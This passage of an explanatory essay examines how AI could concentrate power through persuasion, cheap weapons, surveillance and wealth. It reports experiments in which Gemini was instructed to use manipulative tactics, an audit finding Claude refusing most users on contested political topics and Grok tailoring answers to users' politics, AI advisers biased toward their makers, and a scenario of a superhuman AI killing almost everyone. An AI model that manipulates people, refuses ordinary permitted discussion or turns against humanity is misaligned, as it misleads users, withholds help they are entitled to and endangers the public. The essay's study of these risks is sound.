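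Akbulut and colleagues found that instructing Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics usually made it no better at changing people's beliefs or choices than giving it only a hidden goal. Their experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes, though the model may have used them most on people who were already resisting.

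### How far this falls short of mind control

None of these experiments comes close to passing the test. The most striking evidence of reliability comes from the 2026 contest, where 48% of people who opposed a policy before talking to AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. That is a large change for one conversation. But more than half did not switch, some of those who did had presumably started near the middle, and the average effect mostly faded within months. In the US voter study, about 24 people in 25 reported no change in how they intended to vote.

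The persuasion was also open. The voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them. People in the 2026 contest did not know whether their partner was human, but the partner argued openly. There is less evidence on hidden influence. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that chatbots with an undisclosed slant shifted people's views on defence spending, and that participants generally treated the chatbots as neutral helpers. The slant backfired with some people whose values conflicted with it.

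Whether AI can move people against their interests is the hardest part to test, because researchers cannot ethically cause real harm. In the experiments, signing a petition people already agreed with, or giving some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, was hardly against their interests. Participants were also paid volunteers, whereas people outside the studies can close the chat window. The experiments are good evidence that one conversation does not control people, but they don't show what years of daily advice could do, especially from stronger models than those tested.

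### Wide access to persuasive models

Many people could probably obtain a persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, and had it write at least twelve possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

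The method was more expensive than it sounds. The model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, and it needed records of thousands of conversations with real people. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most transcripts from the 2026 contest, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. But open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a company or government could collect its own conversations, so keeping persuasive AI in a few hands looks difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

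Few people have an audience. Even a campaign with an excellent model must get strangers to talk to the model for several minutes, and platforms may block the campaign's accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

### Who reaches people every day

Providers of the leading AI assistants already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people start conversations with these assistants every week. Even if both sides in a political contest could use the best model, its supplier could favour one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

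Assistants' political behaviour can also depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. On contested topics, Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to engage with most users. It engaged more with conservatives but did not accommodate their views. These differences do not show that anyone intended to influence politics. The study warns that whoever controls an assistant's alignment can change this kind of political speech without notice, and that no outsider currently checks it.

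A large audience can matter more than a persuasive model. Suppose a billion people use one assistant, and once a week it nudges each of them a tenth of a point towards some policy, about a hundredth of the effect of a deliberately persuasive conversation. If people lose about 60% of any shift within a month, as in the 2025 follow-up, the average shift levels off at about half a point, when each new nudge only replaces what people have lost since the last. Across a billion users, that is a total shift of 500 million points towards the policy.

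Now suppose that 100 campaigns each get ten million people to have a persuasive conversation and shift their views by five points. Each campaign produces a total shift of 50 million points, so together they produce 5 billion, ten times as much as the assistant. But the campaigns push in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out.

| Campaigns for and against the policy | Net effect of the campaigns | Compared with the assistant |
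|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | None | Nothing |
| 52 and 48 | 200 million points | Two-fifths as much |
| 55 and 45 | 500 million points | The same |
| 70 and 30 | 2 billion points | Four times as much |

The assistant matters more than all the campaigns combined when the campaigns are evenly matched, and less when one side has many more of them. The example assumes that nudges keep working when repeated and that nobody notices them. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound their effects.

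A half-point shift might decide a close vote, but it would not amount to control over anyone. Assistants' influence can also cancel out if they are about equally popular and lean in opposite directions. Influence would be most concentrated if one assistant dominated or a government could pressure all the main providers at once.

### Interference with public understanding

Even weak persuasion could help someone take power if it kept others from organising against them. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, starts from the premise that most people would lose from a seizure of power and so have good reason to resist it together. Anyone trying to take power therefore has a reason to stop others from understanding what is happening.

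This would be easier if AI capabilities were kept secret, or if change came too fast for people without the best AI to follow. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody checked for the bias. Powerful groups could also target individual decision-makers, for instance by lobbying each member of the US Congress with personalised arguments, money and AI help for re-election. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which a proposed merger would give one company 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. People ask their AI advisers about it, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest.

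AI persuasion could weaken resistance to an extreme concentration of power without amounting to mind control. To resist, people have to notice the danger, agree that it is serious and act at about the same time. An influence far too weak to convert a committed opponent might still keep enough undecided people unsure until it was too late. The persuasion experiments have not tested this possibility. 80,000 Hours calls this kind of interference the least studied of the routes to extreme power concentration that it considers, and thinks it probably would not be enough by itself to produce that outcome.

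People may also be able to resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped protect people when they saw it before a model tried to change their views. Suspicion of the source seems to help too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. The strongest warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the party the participant opposed.

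In that experiment, however, ChatGPT was arguing for positions on which most economists agree, so the warnings made people less willing to accept information that was probably correct. Someone who wanted to confuse the public could exploit this effect by spreading distrust of honest sources. Labelling a message as AI-generated is not much of a defence either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make messages less persuasive.

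Personal AI filters might do better, because people are bad at spotting false claims and a filter could check an adviser's claims as they arrive and point out omissions. 80,000 Hours likewise recommends building AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. But a filter's independence depends on who supplies it, and one built on the adviser's own model would probably share its bias. An open-weight model on the user's own machine would be safe from later changes, but it would keep any slant from its training.

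A filter that saw only one person's conversations could also miss an adviser that treated conservatives and liberals differently. To find that bias, people with different politics or independent auditors would have to compare the answers each group received.

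## The argument that wide access to destructive weapons would be catastrophic

A cheap weapon of mass destruction would need only one willing user, so the danger would grow with the number of people who could get it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known version of this argument. AI persuasion differs because it is worth most to those who already have a large audience.

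### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than caution.

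Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which atomic bombs depend. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

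Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A government could have closed physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and so would physicists abroad. No one could have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

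Bostrom generalises from this example to the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law. No global body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

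Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than a billion people today) or a fall in world output of over half that lasts more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A technology can by default destroy civilisation without being both very easy to use and enormously destructive. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities there might survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, only one group anywhere would have to succeed, and he would expect civilisation to end within a few years.

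Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Some technology makes mass destruction cheap.
2. AI brings that technology within many people's reach.
3. At least a few of those people would use it.
4. Defence cannot keep up.

The premise about cheap destruction is a guess about an invention that no one is known to have made. An engineered pandemic is the most plausible candidate, because pathogens copy themselves. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. The premise about reach is already partly true. Capabilities spread within months, but AI has so far spread biological knowledge much further than the ability to make a weapon.

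### The many-actors calculation

Suppose N people could carry out an attack, and each independently has a chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that nobody attacks is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million capable people, each with a one-in-a-million chance, that is about 63% a year. In the table, p stays at one in a million and N varies.

| People who could attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Chance in ten years |
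|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

When the chance of an attack is small, giving ten times as many people access to a destructive weapon makes an attack about ten times as likely. Once at least one attack is nearly certain, widening access further leads to more attacks.

The result depends heavily on p, the yearly chance per person, which nobody has measured. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment could deter, but he gives no data, and his figure is a share of the population rather than a yearly chance. If p were one in a hundred million, a million capable people would produce a 1% risk each year instead of 63%.

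The assumption of independence is also wrong. People join groups, copy one another and react to the same wars and grievances. Suppose the million people belong to 1,000 groups of 1,000. Each group has a one-in-a-million chance of acting each year, and if it acts, every member carries out an attack. The average is still one attack a year, but the chance of any attack in a given year falls from 63% to 0.1%, because attacks come a thousand at a time.

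Bunching attacks makes the world much safer if a single attack could kill billions, since the other 999 attacks in a group of a thousand add little to the harm. But it makes the world more dangerous if devastating civilisation would take hundreds of ruined cities. Independent attackers who together average one attack a year would almost never destroy hundreds of cities in the same year, but a thousand attackers acting as a group would do so whenever they acted.

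One attack may also make later ones more or less likely. Bostrom expects that after the first nuclear attack by an individual, everyone would know it was possible and more people would consider it. However, governments and suppliers would become much more careful. The 63% figure shows how small individual risks add up, but it is not a forecast.

### How many people would try

Few people want mass death. Most killers have a particular victim or a political aim, and releasing a contagious disease could also kill their own families and supporters. But Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

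The formula counts only people who are able to attack, and willingness and ability seldom go together. If a million people together made an average of one attempt a year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a successful attack would be about 1% a year, or 10% over a decade. That is still alarming for an event that could kill a billion people. But reducing the share of attempts that succeed can lower the risk as much as reducing the number of attempts.

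Changing people's motives would probably help less. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing person or a hundred thousand, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual therefore prevents disaster only if the number of people required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans five powers of ten, the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 5, or about 6%.

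That estimate is for a weapon that an average person could use, where thousands of willing people would remain after the halving. A new weapon might at first be usable only by specialists in a certain kind of laboratory, and Bostrom thinks screening them more closely could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years. This case may be more relevant for now, since AI seems to help trained biologists more than beginners with work that might lead to a weapon.

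### Whether defence can keep up

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that whether a technology favours attack or defence can change as both sides increase their investment, even if they do so at the same rate.

In their model, a program has a fixed number of flaws, which attackers and defenders search for separately. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defenders have missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defenders miss. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to use 10 × 0.9 = 9. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect to use 25, but if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

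The model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. In practice, repairs can lag far behind discovery, as they did with the flaws Anthropic reported. The last column of the table therefore extends the model to defenders who fix only a quarter of the flaws they find.

| Flaws found by each side | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable if defenders fix a quarter |
|---|---|---|
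| 10 | 9 | About 10 |
| 50 | 25 | About 44 |
| 90 | 9 | About 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

If defenders are slow to repair software flaws, improvements in the tools for finding those flaws keep helping attackers, however good the tools become. Whether AI favours defenders in cybersecurity may therefore depend more on how quickly they repair flaws than on how good the tools are.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can hold the whole border. Missile defence is probably an exception. If one interceptor meets each missile and works 80% of the time, about 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and about 20 out of 100, so when both sides spend ten times as much, the target takes ten times as many hits. The defender cannot just keep adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

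The paper leaves pathogens to future work. Defence can overtake attack in its software model, but for the same to happen with pathogens, defenders would have to cover nearly every route of infection. Clean indoor air would protect against many airborne diseases at once, including unknown ones, whereas a vaccine usually protects against one disease and may arrive after it has spread.

History gives some reason for optimism. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that attackers and defenders have both become far more capable in computing and biology without much change in the balance between them. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* likens fears that this balance will be badly upset to predictions that dwindling oil supplies would bring down civilisation. People do spend more on protection as losses rise, just as producers look for more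 oil when prices are high. But *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, objects that deaths in conflict, part of his evidence, do not measure the balance. Few people may die because attacking is hard, or because few states want a war. People also can't learn from their losses unless they survive the first one.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a scenario in which AI cures cancer by 2029 and a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve.

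He suggests that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, which together make an 18-fold reduction. He puts the combined effect at perhaps 10 to 20 times, which he thinks would stop even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an outbreak dies out when that number falls below one. A tenfold reduction would therefore be too small to stop measles, though an 18-fold one would just about do it. The estimate also depends on nearly everyone adopting the measures.

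Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", rather than "hunt down all the wolves". The scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo (2025), replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that people sometimes have to hunt the wolves, just as police hunt murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He also expected the companies with the strongest AI to merge with or crush any rival that could have built the defences. In the same discussion, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time, since even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in them.

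That debate is mostly about a single dominant AI that has turned against humanity. Buterin's argument seems stronger when the attackers are a small group of people with a downloaded model, because defenders would have better models and far more money. But defenders would still have to make air filters and install them in millions of buildings before the attack.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

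The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should focus on defence rather than on keeping AI capabilities scarce. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they contrast non-proliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, with resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

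Nuclear non-proliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They argue that it was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since its basic methods are public and rivals catch up within months. Governments trying to preserve scarcity would have to control open-weight models, then access to hosted models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. If cheaper training then made the capabilities widely available anyway, a society that had relied on scarcity would have few other defences.

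Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is cybersecurity. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, patched faster and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not ration computers. Automated tools could find flaws at a scale no human could match, and they were free to everyone, but defenders made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this period was painful, as 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline for a time, and they expect AI to bring another rough transition for hospitals, schools and power grids.

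*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that a model's refusals deserve little trust, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and browser warnings target the fraud itself, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be checks on people who buy materials.

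The cybersecurity precedent is weakest for the worst cases. Society could learn from computer worms because it survived them, but it might not survive an engineered pandemic. Resilience also needs many agencies and companies to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not good at organising this. If the government fails to organise it, the defences that the argument for resilience relies on will not be in place.

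The two approaches also overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan count the screening of synthetic DNA orders as resilience, yet it works by keeping dangerous material away from most people. Bostrom recommends going further and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Biology may therefore have a physical bottleneck that AI models lack, and governments could control it without deciding who may use a model.

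### Policing everyone

Bostrom supports partial measures like these but doubts they would work against every black ball. If a weapon's materials were as common as glass and batteries, controlling their supply would be useless. He sees two remedies for general protection: extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

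Accuracy would be harder to achieve. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were a plotter, there would be about 8,000 plotters. A system that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would miss 80 plotters and flag 800,000 innocent people, about a hundred for every plotter it caught. Bostrom thinks the public might accept jailing people at that ratio after losing a few great cities. But if one attack could kill billions, 80 missed plotters would be far too many.

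Policing by individual states would not be enough either, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizons could shelter a group that would use the weapon. Some authority would have to compel that country to comply, and under Bostrom's hypothesis it could be either a world institution or one dominant superpower. He adds that the system might have to exist before anyone discovers the weapon, since there could be only hours or days of warning.

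The remedy for wide access to weapons would thus concentrate a great deal of power. Whoever ran the surveillance could use it against political opponents as easily as against terrorists, and people with no peaceful way to object might become more willing to use violence. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a system built with good intentions is ready for a later ruler to use for repression. A world government would also share the danger he saw in a bad singleton, because no outside rival could correct it.

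Bostrom suggests reducing this danger by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and by showing officials only the information they need. This would help while the parties remained independent, but a government that controlled all of them could ignore the rule. He does not judge whether the remedies would be worth their risks. His argument supports them only in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and supports them less if more limited measures, such as clean air and checks on DNA orders, would stop the most likely weapons.

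### When only a few hold the weapon

Nuclear weapons show that restriction can keep a weapon in few hands without preventing its holders from using it or building more. More than 80 years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. But their only uses in war, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, came when a single country had them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and by 1986 the superpowers had about 70,000 warheads.

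The many-actors formula also applies to a world with few holders. Two states that each had a 1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war would together produce a risk of about 2% a year, the same as 20,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance per year. Over 40 years, the risk would reach 55%. The Cold War superpowers were not independent, since each reacted to the other, but the example shows that cutting the number of holders helps little if those who remain are much more likely to attack.

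Holders of destructive weapons could have ordinary motives for using them. Very few individuals would destroy a city for its own sake, but an ordinary government might strike first because it feared that its enemy was about to attack. Bostrom treats this as a separate kind of vulnerability, "safe first strike". Surveillance of ordinary citizens would do little to prevent it.

Experts disagree about how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, and the fact that none occurred does not settle the question. President Kennedy put the odds during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. According to a later analysis of near misses, which Bostrom cites, the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk had always been very low.

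The count of nine nuclear states also understates how many people could have started a war. Bostrom cites evidence that for much of the Cold War American leaders delegated launch authority several ranks down, and that even more officers were physically able to launch. Restricting a weapon to governments also leaves open who will control those governments. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

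Deterrence gave each superpower a reason not to strike first, but it depended on weapons that could survive an attack. From the mid-1960s, both sides had enough of these, especially on submarines that were very hard to find, to make retaliation likely. A state that was the only holder of an AI-enabled weapon would not face that threat of retaliation. Even if several states held the weapon, they might not face it either if the weapon could disable an opponent's forces before they responded. Bostrom notes that AI, drones and better sensors already threaten to weaken nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals.

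## The argument that AI concentrates wealth, and that wealth becomes power

In one influential argument, ordinary business concentrates power without anyone using a weapon or planning to take control. AI takes over work that people now do for wages, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital (AI systems, chips, robots and every other input to production besides labour). Few people own much capital. As wages shrink, governments come to depend more on taxes from AI companies than on citizens' work. Citizens then lose bargaining power, because a strike or a refusal to serve in the army does the government little harm.

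Any of these steps could fail. A country could automate most work and still spread ownership widely, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might still need their votes.

### When automation lowers labour's share

Labour share is the part of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share at around 60% of US output for over a century. Workers can still get richer as their share falls. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour share falls from 60% to 40%, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 80.

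Automation can lower or raise the share of income that goes to workers. Suppose a clinic visit consists of a diagnosis and an hour of nursing, each done by a person for $50. If an AI takes over the diagnosis for $25, the workers' share of the price falls from 100% to 67% ($50 of $75). If the AI's price later falls to $5, their share rises to 91% ($50 of $55). The two tasks are complements, meaning that every visit needs both, so when the machine is cheap, most of the money goes to the part that only people can do. A robot nurse that costs $10 an hour would end this, because human nurses would have to accept $10 or lose the work.

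Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, illustrate the same difference with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less and workers' hands become more valuable. A robot that swings its own hammer doesn't need a worker, so the millionth robot can be as useful as the first.

Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, doubling the capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by 2^((σ−1)/σ). If labour starts with 60% of income, this doubling raises its share to 75% when σ is 0.5, leaves it unchanged when σ is 1, and lowers it to about 51% when σ is 2.

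The economist Thomas Piketty argued that capital has long substituted easily for labour (σ above 1), so that the fortunes of the rich tend to grow until a war or a reckless heir destroys them. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US, and they note that capital's share of income has stayed roughly constant for centuries. But they think he will be right once machines can do every job. Labour's share of income would then fall towards zero, regardless of the historical estimates.

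The argument depends on whether any valuable work will remain that only people can do. If some does, Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could even rise. Parents may always want a human teacher, for instance. Drago and Laine reply in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments would have little reason to pay for schools if the pupils were never going to produce anything. Rich customers could still spend a great deal on human teachers, nurses and musicians, but those workers' wages would depend on what a small group of people chose to buy.

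### Who owns the capital

Inequality in ownership matters more as capital's share of income grows. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly homes, which would probably gain much less from automation than companies.

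Trammell and Patel think that if all income came from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the rich save more and can invest in promising private companies that small savers cannot. Small differences in growth compound, so if one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 7%, the ratio between them doubles every 25 years.

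New entrepreneurs have often become richer than people with established fortunes, which slows the concentration of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop when AI systems do the inventing and investing, because whoever already owns the most capital will own those systems too. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up, because those countries' main underused resource is labour, which AI would replace.

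### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine connect this economic argument to politics by comparing AI with oil. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce profits and taxes, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, has much less economic reason to look after its people. It needs enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port, but it gains little from educating everyone else. Drago and Laine call the equivalent problem with AI the "intelligence curse".

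They expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop other industries, whereas AI does not run out. Oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, whom AI and robots could eventually replace.

A change in where a government gets its revenue would be an early sign that AI wealth is becoming political power. In 2022, all corporate taxes together made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a few AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, their threat to move abroad could worry ministers more than a protest by people who paid no tax.

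Oil states have not all suffered the "resource curse" to the same degree. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had an autocrat who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. So resource income alone does not determine how a ruler treats the population. Drago and Laine cite research finding that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. They doubt such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

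Norway, which did best, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives established democracies some hope, although Norway still relied on human officials and soldiers after it found oil.

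The comparison to oil states also fits only countries that have AI companies to tax. A country without them would lose tax revenue from wages and gain little in return, unless it found a way to tax foreign providers. It would be more like a country whose main export is no longer in demand.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They accept that industrial workers may have won the vote because factories needed them, but they argue that people can also have real power by being able to destroy things. AI might spread that ability widely even as it makes workers unnecessary. This safeguard relies on the same wide access to weapons that Bostrom feared. Trammell and Patel hope for a threat big enough to earn people a say in government but too small to devastate the world. Nobody has shown that a threat of that size exists or would be stable, and an engineered pandemic would be far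 larger.

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that governments still have a reason to invest in people. Trammell and Patel call any attempt to keep labour essential permanently "hopeless". Both could be right, since such tools might preserve workers' bargaining power for some years and give a country time to strengthen its institutions, even if they can't keep labour essential permanently.

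### Gradual Disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems cannot work without people. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and an ideology that kills its followers eventually has none left. People rarely notice that this dependence protects them, because they have never lived without it.

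Competition would erode human control over decisions. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide at once, and a country with slow human officials falls behind a rival with fast automated ones. The changes would also reinforce one another, as companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for looser rules and then grow richer. Even redistribution has a drawback in this account, because the state gains economic leverage over citizens if they live on its payments instead of paying taxes to it. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked.

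This argument differs from the intelligence curse in who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly fear that the people who run governments and AI companies will neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose control too, because AI systems would make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for any human to supervise. They also write that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, whereas Drago and Laine propose a programme of technology and political reform.

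*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash, a war or a popular revolt against automation could interrupt it, though perhaps only for a time. The argument is also weak in assuming that owners who delegate decisions will lose control. Shareholders today understand little of what their companies do each day, yet they can still sack the board and collect dividends. Owners with honest and obedient AI systems might stay in charge in the same way. The argument is strongest if AI advisers are subtly unreliable, or if owners who stop to check the advisers' work soon lose to those who don't.

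### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A company or country could also come to dominate the world economy just by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose it produces 1% of the world's output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else's grows by 5%. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's then grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.9, each year. To go from 1% to 99% of the total, that ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes a little over 14 years.

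| Years | Leader's share of world output | Everyone else's output (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 5 | 20% | 128 |
| 7 | 48% | 141 |
| 10 | 86% | 163 |
| 14 | 98.8% | 198 |

In this example, the leader takes nothing from anyone, and everyone else becomes nearly twice as rich. The result depends on the gap in growth rates lasting. If the rest of the world learned to grow by 50% a year, the leader would need about 32 years to reach 99%. If the leader doubled only every five years, it would need about a century. If its growth fell to 5% after the first five years, it would stay at 20%.

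Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, suggests why such a gap might open. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can spend its output on building more of them, which increases output further. In the simplest version of this model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a larger economy pulls steadily further ahead of a smaller one.

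Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The US has about 25% of world output, so the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. The leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the US about 73% of world output. In this model an actor with 1% would fall behind, so the 14-year example requires another advantage, such as a technology that nobody else has.

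No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and if a country suddenly stopped trading, its output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. Forethought thinks a leading country might accept that loss, or reduce trade gradually, if fast growth would soon make up for it.

Imitation is a stronger obstacle. Followers can copy in months what a leader took years to discover, and they can distil any model the leader sells. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers. If one helped a German manufacturer build better robots, for example, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought therefore thinks a country could outgrow the world only with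 a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A bloc of allies might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, but its members would have to trust one another not to try to outgrow the rest of the bloc in the same way.

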